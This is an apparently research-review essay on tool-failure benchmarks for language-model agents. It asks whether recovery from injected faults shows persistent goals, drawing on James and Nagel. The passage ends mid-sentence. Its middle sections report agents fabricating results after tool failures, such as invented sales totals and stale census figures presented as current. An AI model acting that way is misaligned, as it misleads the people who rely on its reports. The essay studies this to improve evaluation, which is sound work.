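# Tool-failure benchmarks for language-model agents as evidence of persistent goals

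## What recovery from a fault could show about a goal

A language-model agent is a large language model that runs in a loop, with a task to finish and a set of tools it can call, such as a database query, a file reader, a web request or a calculator. In 2026 several research groups tested such agents by breaking their tools mid-task and counting how many runs still ended well. This count is useful in practice because tools often fail in ordinary use. It could also be read as evidence that an agent that recovers has a goal and keeps pursuing it when the usual way of reaching it fails. That interpretation relies on a form of argument that is older than computers and has known weak points.

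### Agents, tools and injected faults

An ordinary program, the scaffold, sends the model the task, a description of each tool and a system prompt, which is a set of standing instructions from the developer. The model replies with text, which may include a request to run a query or open a file. The scaffold carries out the request, adds the result to the conversation and sends everything back to the model. This repeats until the model replies without calling a tool or the run reaches a limit. Kraishan (2026), in *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures*, stopped each trial after 15 tool calls, while Kaynar, Yan and Kingsford (2026), in *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate*, allowed 20 steps. The model has no direct access to the database and receives only the text the scaffold sends, so a scaffold that retries failed calls without telling the model can change the outcome of a run even when the model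 is the same.

Fault injection means deliberately making a tool or an environment misbehave at a chosen point to see how the system responds. Kraishan describes it as an old practice in dependable computing, the engineering of systems that people must be able to rely on. Companies now do the same to their live services to find weaknesses before their customers do. Engineers in this field measure whether the system recovers, and they have no particular reason to ask what it was trying to do.

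To test agents, the experimenters put a layer of code between the scaffold and the tools. In the test environment of Kaynar and colleagues, each of 30 tasks specifies a target tool and sometimes a piece of text that the call must contain. The first call that matches fails. The files, databases and local web server are real, every task has a known correct answer, and the designers left at least one other way to reach it. With this setup, the fault occurs at the same point in the task for different models, and the experimenters can compare the agent's answer with the correct one.

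Two distinctions between faults matter for everything that follows. An explicit fault announces itself with an error message, such as a timeout or a "not found" notice. A silent fault returns a well-formed result that happens to be wrong or incomplete, with nothing to mark it. The other distinction concerns what happens next. A transient fault can clear when the agent repeats the call, and a permanent fault never does. *When Tools Fail* (2026), which introduces a benchmark named ToolMaze, crosses the two distinctions to get four cases. A busy server that answers on the next attempt is explicit and transient, and a file that the agent has no permission to read is explicit and permanent. A tool that returns one corrupted figure and then behaves is silent and transient; a query that drops half the rows every time is silent and permanent. (The papers' own vocabulary varies. ToolMaze's word for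 silent faults is "implicit", and Kaynar and colleagues call permanent faults "persistent", a word that has another job here.)

### An old test of purpose

The American psychologist William James gave the classic version of the argument in 1890, in the opening chapter of *The Principles of Psychology* (1918 printing). Iron filings fly to a nearby magnet, but if a card covers its poles, they press against the card forever and never pass round its edge. Romeo moves towards Juliet just as directly when nothing stands in the way, but if someone builds a wall between them, he climbs it or finds another way round. James makes the same contrast between air bubbles, which stay trapped under an upturned jar of water, and a live frog, which explores until it finds the rim. He describes the difference as "the fixed end, the varying means", and takes the pursuit of ends with a choice of means as the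 criterion of mind.

James also reports an experiment that amounts to fault injection. If a physiologist puts acid on the right knee of a headless frog, the right foot wipes it off. If that foot is amputated first, the frog will often use the left one instead. Two writers of the time, Pflüger and Lewes, argued that a mechanism could not do this, because a trigger that fires one barrel of a gun does not fire the other when the first is empty. James declines to say whether they were right. One chapter later, he describes the wiping movements of a frog that has only its spinal cord left, including its use of the substitute foot, and says they are regular enough to resemble those of a jumping-jack. So an animal without a brain can reach the same end by different means, and a careful observer may still suspect a built-in mechanism with a backup. Inferring a goal from Romeo's behavior feels safe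 largely because everyone already knows what he wants.

Twentieth-century philosophers and biologists tried to keep the test and drop the appeal to a mind. Ernest Nagel, a philosopher of science, set out the version that most later writers cite in *Goal-Directed Processes in Biology* (1977), which belongs to the John Dewey lectures he gave at Columbia University that year. His account rests on two properties, and Tugby (2024), in *The property of goal-directedness*, states them in a form precise enough to apply to software:

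- Plasticity: a system is plastic with respect to an outcome if and only if it achieves that outcome from different starting positions or by alternative causal paths.
- Persistence: a system is persistent with respect to an outcome if and only if, when disturbances within a certain range occur, it makes compensatory changes that keep it on course for that outcome.

A disturbance is anything that would prevent the outcome if the system did not adjust. In Tugby's example, a falcon shows plasticity by heading for its prey from wherever it is in the field, and persistence by correcting its flight when the prey moves.

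Daniel McShea, a biologist at Duke University, uses the same pair in *Upper-directed systems* (2012). He defines persistence as returning to an earlier trajectory after an error, and plasticity as finding the same trajectory from different starting points. *Agency as Internal Control* (2024), a later chapter built on his theory, repeats both definitions and adds that goal-directedness in this sense requires no intentionality. A homing torpedo, for example, is goal-directed in this sense. The claim that an agent persists towards a goal is therefore much weaker than it sounds, and easier to test.

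Lee and McShea (2020), in *Operationalizing Goal Directedness*, turned the two properties into measurements. They measure persistence as how much more likely an entity is, after a disturbance, to move towards the goal than away from it, compared with chance. The comparison is essential, because something that wanders at random will also head the right way part of the time. For plasticity they look at how much the path lengthens as the starting point moves further from the goal, and they compare this with an entity that always takes the straight line. Both are matters of degree, and both need many trajectories, since a single one could be luck. They also warn that the scores cannot by themselves show whether a system is goal-directed. A marble in a bowl makes the reason plain: as Bedau, in *Goal-directed systems and the good*, points out, it reaches the bottom from any side and returns there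 after a push, and nobody thinks it has a goal. (Whether a simple feedback device such as a thermostat has one is a longer dispute.)

The definitions apply to agents fairly easily. The injected fault is the disturbance. A retry, which repeats the failed call with the same tool, is the weakest form of compensatory change. Rerouting, which reaches the same result through another tool, source or sequence of steps, shows both persistence and plasticity. The correction for chance is harder to apply. The random walk is an obvious null model for a bacterium in a dish, but an agent with a broken database has no null model until somebody specifies what a system without the goal would have done.

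### From recovery to a goal

Set out in steps, the argument from recovery runs like this:

1. The fault blocks the agent's usual means to a result.
2. The agent changes its means.
3. It reaches the same result.
4. So it was pursuing that result.

Experimenters can observe the first three, but they have to infer the fourth as the best explanation. That inference is weaker when the competing explanations are more plausible.

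Even the observable steps need careful interpretation. In Kraishan's experiments, the fault occurs once and later calls behave normally, so the agent's original method is blocked for only one call and often works on a retry. The first step holds in full only for permanent faults. The third step depends on what counts as the same result. Experimenters can inspect the end state, meaning the condition of the files, records or accounts when the run is over, or rely on the agent's account of it, and the two may disagree. A recovery rate is the share of runs counted as recovered, but experimenters use different criteria. Kraishan requires the end state to match exactly the one that the same model reached in a run without a fault, while Kaynar and colleagues compare the final answer with the correct one.

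An agent might have to report a month's sales total. The rows in the sales database add up to 48,750 dollars, and a backup file with the same records is in a nearby folder. The agent sends its query and gets the message "database is locked".

An agent whose database query fails because of a lock may send the same query again. If the lock has cleared, the agent gets the rows, adds them up and reports the right total. Any study would count this as a recovery, but the agent has not changed its means, and the retry worked only because the obstacle was gone. William James's iron filings would also reach the magnet if someone kept lifting the card between them.

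The agent may look for another source, find the backup file, check that it covers the right month and add up the figures there. This behavior is the closest to Romeo finding a way past the wall, and it is the best case for the argument that the agent has a persistent goal. Some doubt remains, because if the system prompt mentions the backup, the agent has followed directions. If the backup is a week old, the agent has worked around the fault well but reached a wrong total, and only a comparison with the true total will reveal the error.

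The agent may also make up a plausible figure, say 47,200, and present it as the total. This is fabrication, which means asserting as fact a result that the agent never validly obtained. The manager who asked for the total still gets a number, and a scorer that checks only whether the run ended with an answer would count the run as a success.

An agent may also report that the database was locked and that it has no total to give. A recovery rate counts this honest report as a failure, but it is weak evidence against a goal, because someone who wants the true total and has no way to get it should do the same. Tests that look for success have trouble with goals that the system does not reach, a difficulty philosophers call the problem of failure. Tugby takes up an example from an earlier critic of Nagel, in which a person really intends to unlock a door but would give up on seeing an intimidating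 lock. An agent that stops at the first error message may be like that person. Its goal may also have been narrower from the start, for instance to run the query and pass on whatever came back.

*Fabrication After Tool Failure* (2026) points out that developers' deployment prompts do not specify whether an agent should fabricate a result or report the failure, so the agent has to decide on some other basis. That choice is better evidence of the agent's goal than its recovery rate is. A study that reports only "recovered" and "not recovered" omits the choice, whereas Kaynar and colleagues record it by classifying every run as correct, fabricated or honest failure.

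### Other explanations of the same recovery

The dullest rival is a fixed retry rule, and its success rate is easy to work out. Suppose that a fault lifts with probability 1/2 each time the agent repeats the call, independently of earlier attempts. This is how Kaynar and colleagues set up their transient faults, which are timeouts, network errors and locked databases. A program that makes up to *n* retries fails only if every one of them fails, and the probability of that is 0.5 multiplied by itself *n* times. So the program clears the fault with probability

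P(cleared) = 1 − 0.5^*n*

which is 50% for one retry, 75% for two and 87.5% for three. The program is a few lines long, and it contains nothing about sales, totals or managers. Against a permanent fault it clears nothing, whatever *n* is.

This supplies the missing null model, at least for retries. A three-retry loop can clear 87.5% of transient faults of this kind, so an agent with a lower recovery rate has done no better than the loop could. (The four agents that Kaynar and colleagues tested gave correct answers in 55 to 60% of such runs, but the figures are not strictly comparable because the agents also had to get the rest of a multi-step task right.) Three of the nine fault types in that study are transient. The three-retry program would clear about 29% of faults in a test that used all nine types equally often, 87.5% if all the faults were transient, and none if all were permanent.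 A recovery rate that pools the two kinds therefore reflects the experimenters' mix of faults as well as the agent's behavior. Recovery from permanent faults is the part that could be evidence about goals, because there the agent must find another way or do without.

The scaffold could also be the source of a recovery. It can repeat failed calls before the model sees the failure, or add advice to the error message. In either case, the recovery comes at least partly from ordinary code written in advance. *Same Error, Different Recovery* (2026) ran the same models with and without such a layer, and for one small model the pass rate on one class of explicit faults rose from 3% to 43%. A scaffold can also hide a model's ability. *Invariant-Aware Harness Enforcement to Protect LLM Agents from Silent API Failures* (2026) describes a flaw in ToolMaze's loop. When a model wrote several tool calls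 in one reply, the loop ran only the first but kept the whole reply in the conversation, so the model then worked from a record that included calls that had never run. If an agent goes wrong after that, the cause is false information about the state of its task rather than a dropped goal. To credit a recovery to the model, researchers have to hold the scaffold fixed and describe what it does.

Kraishan's system prompt also makes the result hard to interpret, because it tells the agent to keep working toward the goal if a tool behaves unexpectedly. That instruction is sensible in a working product, but an agent that carries on under it may be pursuing the task or obeying the instruction, and its behaviour will look much the same either way. Even if following the instruction is a way of having the goal, the persistence came from the developer along with the task, and the experiment gives no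 reason to expect it in an agent whose prompt lacks that line. Running the same tasks without the line would separate the two explanations and take fairly little work.

Training can have a similar effect that is harder to see. A model that has seen thousands of examples in which a timeout leads to a second attempt, or a missing file to a directory listing, may make those moves by habit whenever it meets the same kind of message. Kraishan cites PALADIN, a system whose developers trained agents on injected errors and reported that recovery rose from 23.75% to 89.86%. If the habits cover only the errors in the training data, they are closer to the frog's spare foot. If they produce sensible detours when both the faults and the tasks are unlike any in training, the agent has considerable plasticity on Nagel's definition, however it acquired it. It is hard to say where habit ends and a goal begins,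 so Lee and McShea's view that goal-directedness comes in degrees suits this case better than a yes or no. A recovery rate on kinds of fault that the model has not practised would help, but outsiders can rarely establish which those are for commercial models.

On the last rival explanation, the agent does pursue a goal, but that goal is not to find the true total. It may instead be working steadily towards an answer that looks complete, in the right format and with a confident figure in it. When the tools work, the easiest way to produce such an answer is to find the true total, so both goals lead to the same behaviour. Tugby retells the philosopher Israel Scheffler's example of this problem, in which a cat crouches at a mousehole from which nothing comes out. The cat may be after a mouse, but its behaviour also fits other hypotheses, since it would go for a bowl of cream if one appeared.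 Watching it crouch for longer does not show which goal it has. To find out, one has to change the circumstances so that the candidate goals would lead to different actions.

A fault can make agents with different goals behave differently, which is the best reason to take these experiments seriously as evidence about goals. If the database is permanently locked, an agent that wants the true total will go to the backup or admit that it has no figure, while one that wants a complete-looking answer can write any number. Silent faults reveal less about an agent's goal than they first appear to. In one run that Kaynar and colleagues describe, the tool returned half of the rows, and the agent added them up and reported total revenue of 32,000 dollars when the correct figure was 48,750. They class this as fabrication, and the harm to anyone relying on the figure is the same as if the agent had made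 it up. But the agent may have wanted the true total and failed to notice that half the data was missing. That kind of explanation is much less plausible when an agent invents a figure after a plain error message.

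## Noticing a failed tool and recovering from it

An agent can respond to a fault only if it notices it. Researchers who study people supervising automated machinery have long treated missing a malfunction and mishandling it as separate failures. Most agent benchmarks count both as failed runs. Kraishan's *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures* measures the two separately. It also measures how much an agent's results vary when nothing goes wrong, which changes how its recovery rates should be interpreted.

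### The experiment

The tasks come from *The Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard (BFCL)*, a benchmark of how well models call software functions. In its multi-turn part, the tools act on small simulated worlds written in Python, such as a file system, a trading account, a travel-booking service or the controls of a car. Each world keeps its own state, which an experimenter can inspect afterwards. Kraishan sampled 24 tasks from 312 suitable ones, balanced them across these settings and fixed the set before running any trial. A typical task has five user messages, and the agent receives the next one only when it replies without calling a tool.

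There are four kinds of fault:

- Timeout: the call returns a timeout error.
- Missing tool: a tool disappears from the agent's list, and the agent gets a notice that it is unavailable.
- Schema drift: the tool rejects an argument as unknown, as if a developer had renamed it.
- Silent corruption: the call succeeds, but the answer is wrong. A number moves by 20 to 60%, a list loses an item, or a field changes.

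Corruption changes only the text the agent reads, not the underlying file or account. Each trial has at most one fault, and later calls work normally. The missing tool seems to be an exception, because Kraishan describes it as the only fault that retrying cannot fix.

The six models form three pairs, each with a reasoning model, which writes out its reasoning before acting, and a model from the same family that does not. The pairs are Claude Haiku 4.5 with and without extended thinking, DeepSeek-R1 and DeepSeek-V3, and the thinking and instruct versions of Qwen3. Each model attempted every task twice in each of the five conditions, for 240 trials per model. Another 480 trials tested an extra line in the prompt on the Claude pair, so half of the 1,920 trials used Claude Haiku 4.5. Kraishan excluded 226 trials in which the fault never occurred, mostly because the agent never called the tool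 that was due to fail.

To measure noticing, a second language model read one tool call, its result and what the agent wrote next, and judged whether the agent had treated the result as a problem. It was not told which trials had faults. It also judged calls from the middle of fault-free runs, to find out how often agents report a problem anyway. As a check, one human coder labelled 100 trials. The human and the model agreed on 85.9% of the 92 trials that both had labelled, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.69 (0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect). A finer scheme, with a category for agents that saw an anomaly and explained it away, reached a kappa of only 0.47, and Kraishan bases no claim on it. The judge's only evidence of noticing is what the agent writes, so an agent that spots a bad value and works around it without saying so counts as not having noticed.

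An agent counts as replanning if its first action after the fault uses a different tool or different arguments from the call that failed. It counts as repeating if it calls the same tool three or more times in a row after the fault, whether or not the arguments change.

For recovery, Kraishan compares the end state with that of a reference run, in which the same model did the same task without a fault. Agreement is the share of the reference run's state fields that the trial reproduces:

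A(*S*ₐ, *S*ᵣ) = (number of fields in *S*ᵣ with the same value in *S*ₐ) ÷ (number of fields in *S*ᵣ)

Here *S*ₐ is the state at the end of the trial and *S*ᵣ is the state at the end of the reference run. A trial counts as recovered only if A = 1, so a trial in which nine of ten fields match has A = 0.9 and fails. Comparing against the reference run avoids attributing a failure to the fault when the model could not do the task anyway. However, a model that fails the task in the same way in both runs also counts as recovered.

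### Noticing explicit and silent faults

| Condition | Trials | Noticed | Recovered | Same tool 3+ times in a row | Extra steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No fault | 384 | 26.8% | 63.3% | not defined | +0.01 |
| Timeout | 379 | 91.6% | 59.6% | 21.4% | +0.53 |
| Missing tool | 273 | 91.2% | 39.9% | 12.5% | +1.47 |
| Schema drift | 284 | 91.2% | 59.2% | 17.6% | +1.85 |
| Silent corruption | 374 | 58.8% | 60.4% | 22.2% | +0.56 |

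Agents noticed 91.3% of explicit faults and 58.8% of silent ones. The type of recovery needed does not explain the gap, since the rates for the three explicit faults are within one percentage point of each other, even though a timeout calls for a retry, a missing tool for a new plan and a renamed argument for a reworded call. Timing does not explain it either, since timeouts and corruption both typically occurred at the second step.

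In the first row, agents reported a problem in 26.8% of the 306 fault-free trials, so some of their reports of silent faults would have happened anyway. If the same background rate applied to the faulty runs, 73.2% of them would have had no report without the fault. Corruption raised the reporting rate by 32.0 percentage points, which means it prompted a report in about 44% of those runs. The corresponding figure for explicit errors is about 88%. This correction widens the gap between the two kinds of fault.

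To catch a corrupted value, an agent has to compare it with something else it knows. In these tasks, it might notice that a fuel level exceeds the tank's capacity, or that a list is shorter than it was a moment ago. An error message requires no such comparison. Kraishan concludes that agents react mainly to error messages, and much less to whether the returned data make sense. ToolMaze shows a similar gap in recovery rates.

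Mazumder and Lia (2026), in *AgentCheck*, found much the same result with different tasks. Their software records an agent's tool responses in a normal run, then replays them with one response changed. They tested five agents on 120 scenarios, ten for each of twelve fault types. When the fault was a timeout, an API error, a denied permission or a renamed field, the agents passed between 8.6 and 10 of the ten scenarios on average. With out-of-date, contradictory, irrelevant or empty data, they passed between 4.2 and 5.2. In one scenario, the user asked for India's current population and the tool returned the 2011 census figure of about 1.21 billion, with the year clearly shown. Three agents presented it as current. The other two recognised that it was old and gave a recent figure of about 1.43 billion.

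The two sets of scores in AgentCheck measure slightly different things because their pass rules differ. An agent passes a timeout scenario by admitting the failure and inventing nothing, but to pass a stale-data scenario it has to find the defect itself. Mazumder and Lia wrote the scenarios with silent data faults themselves and treat their findings on them as a hypothesis. The difference between the two kinds of fault matters for recovery rates because a retry rule needs some sign of failure to trigger it. Adding automatic retries to their weakest agent, built on Llama 3.3 70B, raised its passes on timeouts from 3 out of 10 to 10, while its passes on stale data went from 4 to 3.

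In the extra trials on the Claude pair, Kraishan added a line to the system prompt asking the agent to check briefly, after every call, whether the result was what it had expected. The rate at which agents noticed faults rose by 0.6 points in the model without extended thinking and by 2.5 points in the model with it, but neither change was statistically significant. For silent faults, the rate went from 60.6% to 59.6%. *Tools Fail* (2024), which tested whether models detect wrong tool outputs that carry no error signal, had found that a short disclaimer improved detection. Kraishan suggests that the results differ because the earlier models judged a single output on request, while these agents had to spot the anomaly while carrying out a plan. Kraishan tried only one instruction on two closely related models, so the trials cannot establish whether prompting helps in general.

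This limits what silent faults can show about goals. Tugby's falcon, however hungry, will miss its prey if it has not seen the prey move. An agent that mistakes a wrong figure for a right one likewise does not know there is an error to compensate for. In the 41% of corruption trials in which agents reported nothing, the outcome is therefore not evidence for or against a persistent goal.

One reasonable objection is that caring about a result partly consists in checking it. Someone who badly wants the true sales total will recheck a figure that seems low, and an agent that never checks may not have had the true total as its goal. But an agent may also fail to notice because it is bad at spotting anomalies, or because its training didn't make the comparison habitual. The added line directly asking the agent to check made no difference, which slightly favours these last two explanations. To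 distinguish them from a missing goal, experimenters would have to show that the agent can detect the same wrong value when that is its only task.

### More changes of plan, but no more recoveries

In 450 matched pairs of trials, each with the same task and fault, models that reason before acting noticed the fault 9.3 points less often than their non-reasoning counterparts but replanned 10.4 points more often. Their recovery rate was 2.4 points lower, a difference well within chance. Much of the difference in noticing and replanning comes from Qwen3, whose thinking version noticed 16.6 points less often and replanned 17.8 points more often. The differences in the other two model families are in the same direction but smaller and less reliable. DeepSeek-R1 also sometimes wrote tool calls into its message as ordinary text, so those calls never ran.

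Kraishan suggests that deliberation may help a model think of another action more than it helps it check a returned value. But part of the result may come from how replanning is defined. An agent that suspects a corrupted value may repeat the call to check it, which does not count as replanning, while an agent that suspects nothing goes on to its next planned call, which does. A model that notices fewer faults could therefore score higher on replanning. A plain retry after a timeout also counts as a failure to replan, though it is often the right response. Separate results for explicit and silent faults would show how much of the difference remains. A reasoning model might also note an oddity while deliberating but leave it out of its reply, in which case the judge may have missed it.

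A high replanning score is weaker evidence of persistent goals than it seems. James's test requires a fixed end as well as varying means, and the replanning score does not measure whether the new action leads to the same result.

### The run-to-run baseline

Two runs of the same agent on the same task can end differently even when every tool works, because a language model's output is partly random. Kraishan therefore scored the fault-free runs against each other in the same way as the faulty ones, and they ended in the same state only 63.3% of the time. The 59.6% recovery rate after a timeout therefore doesn't mean that the fault ruined four runs in ten. It is 3.7 points below the fault-free rate and falls within that rate's 95% interval of 53.1% to 73.2%.

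A baseline this low does not require a very erratic agent. Suppose that an agent reaches one particular end state in 80% of its runs, and a different one every time in the rest. Two independent runs match only if both reach the common state, and the probability of that is

0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64

So even a fault with no effect would give this agent a "recovery rate" of 64%. Some of the apparent failures could arise because the reference run, rather than the trial being scored, was the unusual one. The six real models varied widely. Claude Haiku 4.5 without extended thinking agreed with itself in 84.4% of cases, while both DeepSeek models and the thinking version of Qwen3 did so in 41.7%.

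Against this baseline, only the missing tool clearly reduced recovery. Its recovery rate was 39.9% (interval 28.1% to 52.4%), and in Kraishan's model the odds of matching the reference run were about a third of those without a fault. The rates for timeouts, schema drift and corruption were all between 59% and 61%. These rates show no clear loss, but with only 24 tasks and two runs of each, a real drop of a few points could easily go undetected. For comparison, *Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026) cites a power analysis by Bjarnason and colleagues in which detecting a two-point gain on a 500-task coding benchmark required about nine runs.

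Kraishan ran the models at temperature 1.0, which leaves plenty of room for chance, but lowering the temperature does not remove this variation. In *WatchPoint* (2026), a study of agents that build websites, 113 of 980 tasks flipped between pass and fail across two equivalent first attempts at temperature 0. A newer model can be much steadier. In *cua-speedrun* (2026), GPT-6 Astra attempted 50 computer-use tasks five times each and received full credit every time on 42 of them and never on six. A task score is a coarser measure than a complete end state, so these results are not directly comparable with the 63.3%, but they do show that the baseline depends heavily on the model and the task. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) warns against borrowing an estimate of variation from another model or set of tasks.

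### Matching end states without an obstacle

Corruption barely changed end states, although agents reported nothing wrong in 41% of those trials. Suppose an agent reads a corrupted fuel level and passes it on to the driver. The run counts as recovered because the car's state is the same as it would have been with the right number, but the driver has false information. The argument from recovery starts with an obstacle to reaching the end state. The corrupted value was not such an obstacle, so the run does not support the argument.

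In *Outcome Monitors*, Panthi and Abdelfattah (2026) found the same thing in other environments. They injected silent faults modelled on real incidents, and two DeepSeek models still completed 67.5% and 65.0% of their tasks without any help. Where they could trace the corrupted values, agents carried them forward in roughly one run in five, and about two thirds of those runs still passed. Their remedy is software that detects a suspect result, warns the agent and lists other tools it could use. It helped mostly on tasks that the fault would otherwise have blocked. In a separate test, a warning without the list of tools did not change the completion rate.

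An agent must notice a fault to respond to it, but noticing does not ensure recovery. In Kraishan's trials, agents recovered in 55.6% of cases when they noticed the fault and in 55.7% when they did not. This comparison is misleading because silent corruption is both hard to notice and fairly harmless to end states. Within the same type of fault, noticing was associated with about 50% higher odds of recovery, but the association shrank and lost statistical significance once Kraishan also allowed for differences between models. *SecondChance* (2026) reports that, in a different test of error recovery, the model gpt-oss-20b acknowledged the error in 61% of one set of runs and corrected it in none.

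That leaves the missing tool as the fault most likely to have blocked the agent's usual means. Agents matched the reference state in about 109 of those 273 trials (39.9%). Some of these may be real cases of rerouting, but the recovery rate can't be used to tell how many. The tasks weren't guaranteed to have a second route, so in some trials the agent may have had none to find. In others, the missing tool may only have supplied information, or the agent may already have finished its important work with it. Kraishan has released the full trajectories, so other researchers could look for runs in which the agent still needed the tool and reached the same result by another method.

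The effort figures are consistent with agents that keep trying. A missing tool added about one and a half steps and a renamed argument nearly two. Kraishan found runs of at least three calls to the same tool after 12.5% to 22.2% of faults, depending on the type, but agents repeated an identical call that often in under 2% of trials, so most were changing something between attempts. Neither measure has a fault-free figure for comparison, however, and an agent may call the same tool several times in a row during an ordinary task. Trials also stopped after 15 tool calls, so an agent that would have recovered on its sixteenth call counts as one that failed. This limit ended 27% of all trials and 23.2% of those without a fault.

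Even where agents did carry on, the experiment gave them two reasons unrelated to any goal of their own. The system prompt included an instruction to keep working toward the goal, which the extra trials kept alongside the line about checking. The user also kept sending requests, so an agent that gave up on one after a timeout went back to work when it received the next. A stricter test would drop the instruction and state the whole task once, at the start.

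## Switching to another tool when one breaks

Kraishan's missing-tool trials did not establish whether the agent had a second route to find. ToolMaze, the benchmark that *When Tools Fail* introduced in June 2026, does, because its designers list every valid route through a task before any agent attempts it. They also put the whole task in one message, so no later user request can restart a stalled agent. ToolMaze therefore comes closer than the other benchmarks to James's test of a fixed end and varying means. However, its headline recovery rate also counts retries and well-judged stops.

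### Building tasks with known routes

The designers wrote 270 simulated tools modelled on real web services for finance, travel, office work, shopping, smart homes and general use. Some tools fetch information, others transform it, and others act on the world, for example by sending an email or booking a flight. The tools return results from fixed tables, so different models get the same results from the same calls. The designers also defined 126 groups of tools, or sequences of tools, that do the same job.

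To create a task, a language model picks tools from this stock and arranges them in a directed acyclic graph, a diagram of arrows that never loop back. Each point is a tool call, and each arrow shows which later call uses its output. Software works through the substitutes and records every valid route. A language model then writes the user's request. In one example, the task is to find Apple's share price in euros, and the request comes from someone who plans to invest and whose account settles in euros. Another language model works out the tool calls from the request alone, and the designers keep the task only if that model's answer matches the graph.

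There are 100 tasks at each of four levels of complexity:

- Single-route tasks are chains of five to seven calls with no alternatives.
- Substitute-tool tasks have a step that the agent can also do with another tool, or with a short series of tools.
- Two-chain tasks have a step that the agent can do through either of two separate chains of tools.
- Multi-branch tasks combine several such choices, take 8 to 15 calls and have six valid routes on average.

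Each task runs once without a fault and once with each of the four fault types, which gives 2,000 cases per model. A transient fault affects only the first call, so one retry always clears it. Explicit transient faults return messages such as "Service Temporarily Unavailable", while explicit permanent faults return messages such as "Tool Permanently Removed" or "License Expired Or Invalid". An agent can usually tell from the message whether a retry is worthwhile. For silent faults, a language model writes a false result in advance, with instructions to make the error obvious to common sense. The result may be a negative price, Tokyo's weather in answer to a question about Beijing, or a confirmed booking with no booking number.

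When several tools can do the same step, the first one the agent calls gets the fault, and the others keep working. The agent therefore cannot avoid the fault by happening to start with the right tool, and it always has a working alternative. In tasks with multiple branches, each branch can produce one fault.

In one substitute-tool task, which involves smart-home devices, the agent calls set_light_state to change a light and gets a permanent error. Repeating the call is useless, but another route leads to the same result. The model that succeeded switched to that route and then completed the steps that both routes share. The model that failed neither retried nor switched, and it also skipped a required check of the device's status. The successful run meets James's criterion, since the agent still changed the light with a different tool.

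### Recovery rate and recovery cost

ToolMaze's recovery rate covers only the runs in which the agent actually met the fault:

recovery rate = (runs that met the fault and recovered) ÷ (runs that met the fault)

An agent recovers by retrying after a transient fault, by taking another valid route, or by stopping when no route remains. The designers score recovery separately from overall task success, so an agent can recover from a timeout and still fail the task because of a later mistake.

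Recovery cost measures wasted calls. For a run that met the fault, it is

*C* = 1 − (*c*\* ÷ max(*c*, *c*\*)) × *s*

where *c* is the number of calls that the agent made from the first faulty response to the end, *c*\* is the smallest number that would have been enough, and *s* is 1 if the task succeeded and 0 if it failed. Suppose that the agent in the smart-home task needs at least three calls after the light's error: the substitute tool, the thermostat and the status check. It first repeats the dead call twice, then makes those three, so *c* = 5 and *c*\* = 3. The cost is 1 − 3/5 = 0.4. This run met the fault and recovered, so taken alone it has a recovery rate of 1 out of 1.

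Four more runs show how the averages work. In one, the agent switches at once, for a cost of 0. In another, it repeats the dead call until it reaches the step limit, and in a third it gives up; both cost 1. In the last, it makes a mistake early on and never gets as far as the light. Of the four runs that met the fault, two recovered, so the recovery rate is 50%. The average cost divides by all five runs, including the one that never met the fault, which counts as 0:

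(0.4 + 0 + 1 + 1 + 0) ÷ 5 = 0.48

A model can therefore look efficient because it often fails before the fault occurs. On two-chain tasks with silent permanent faults, one Qwen model completed no tasks under the standard prompt, yet its recovery cost was only 73%. Every run that reached the fault must have had a recovery cost of 100%, so the other 27 of the 100 runs never reached it.

### Results by type of fault

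The experimenters tested nine models: GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and six open-weight models. They ran each model under each of two system prompts. The standard prompt tells the agent to complete every sub-task, to take every fact from a tool call and never to report a step as done without a result. The failure-aware prompt adds that tools may fail or return unexpected data, and that different combinations of tools may complete the same sub-task. It also tells the agent to check whether results make sense, and to stop and report the problem if no available approach works.

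Under the failure-aware prompt, the models recovered from 81.44% of explicit transient faults and about 28% of silent ones. For permanent faults, the rates were 38.12% and about 18%. *When Tools Fail* attributes the average gap of 37.15 points between explicit and silent faults to too much trust in tool outputs, although ToolMaze does not separately measure whether models noticed the faults, as Kraishan did.

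The 81.44% rate is less impressive than it looks, because a program that retried each failed call once would recover from every one of these faults. A program that called every tool twice and kept the second answer would also recover from the silent transient faults without detecting them, though it would duplicate actions such as sending an email.

The 81.44% and 38.12% recovery rates measure different amounts of work, so the gap between them is not a clean measure of how much harder it is to switch tools than to retry. On two-chain tasks, Claude Sonnet 4.6 recovered from 98% of explicit transient faults and completed 80% of the tasks. With explicit permanent faults, both figures were 35%. DeepSeek V4 Pro shows the same pattern, with 95% and 75% for transient faults and 41% on both measures for permanent ones. After a transient fault, a successful retry apparently counts as recovery whatever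 happens later. After a permanent fault, the runs counted as recovered are nearly the same as those that finish the task, so the recovery rate also reflects mistakes unrelated to the broken tool.

*When Tools Fail* also compares the six open-weight models by size. In a linear fit, each tenfold increase in parameters is associated with a gain of 17.85 percentage points in success when there are no faults, but only 4.88 points in recovery. The paper concludes that recovery is a distinct ability that does not come from general scaling.

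Six models from four developers are weak evidence for this, because they differ in much more than size. Two of them are versions of Qwen3.5, with 35 billion and 397 billion parameters, and neither ability grew noticeably with size between them. Under the standard prompt, the smaller version completed 41.5% of fault-free tasks and the larger 42.0%, while their average recovery rates were 29.5% and 29.6%. The steep line for fault-free success must therefore come largely from differences between model families.

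### Stopping counted as recovery

If a task has only one route and a tool on that route fails permanently, the agent cannot finish. ToolMaze counts the run as recovered if the agent stops there. This makes sense for a benchmark of reliability, since an agent that continues may act on missing or false data. But an agent that stops has failed honestly rather than reached its goal by other means.

*Same Error, Different Recovery*, which reran part of ToolMaze with relocated error messages, states that a pass under a permanent fault means that the model stopped and not that it completed the task. This is right for the runs in that study, which used only the single-route tasks. The scoring rule there requires the agent to reach the broken tool and then call no other. (On that rule, an agent that stopped calling tools and made up the missing value in its final message would apparently pass as well.)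 The claim does not hold for ToolMaze as a whole. In the worked cases in the appendix to *When Tools Fail*, the successful agents respond to explicit permanent faults as follows:

- On a single-route task, the agent stops after a date-conversion tool fails.
- On the substitute-tool task with the light, it switches tools.
- On a two-chain task about weather alerts, it abandons the failed chain and finishes by the other.
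- On a multi-branch finance task, it gets its market data from another source.

When faults are silent and permanent, some stops may count as recoveries even above the single-route level. In the appendix's smart-home example, the successful agent detects corrupted data and halts, although substitute-tool tasks are supposed to have another route.

A simple program shows how much credit stopping can earn. Suppose that it repeats any failed call once and stops if the call fails again. It would recover from every explicit transient fault. Against explicit permanent faults it would score 100% on single-route tasks and zero at the other three levels, for an average of 25%. Its overall rate for explicit faults would be

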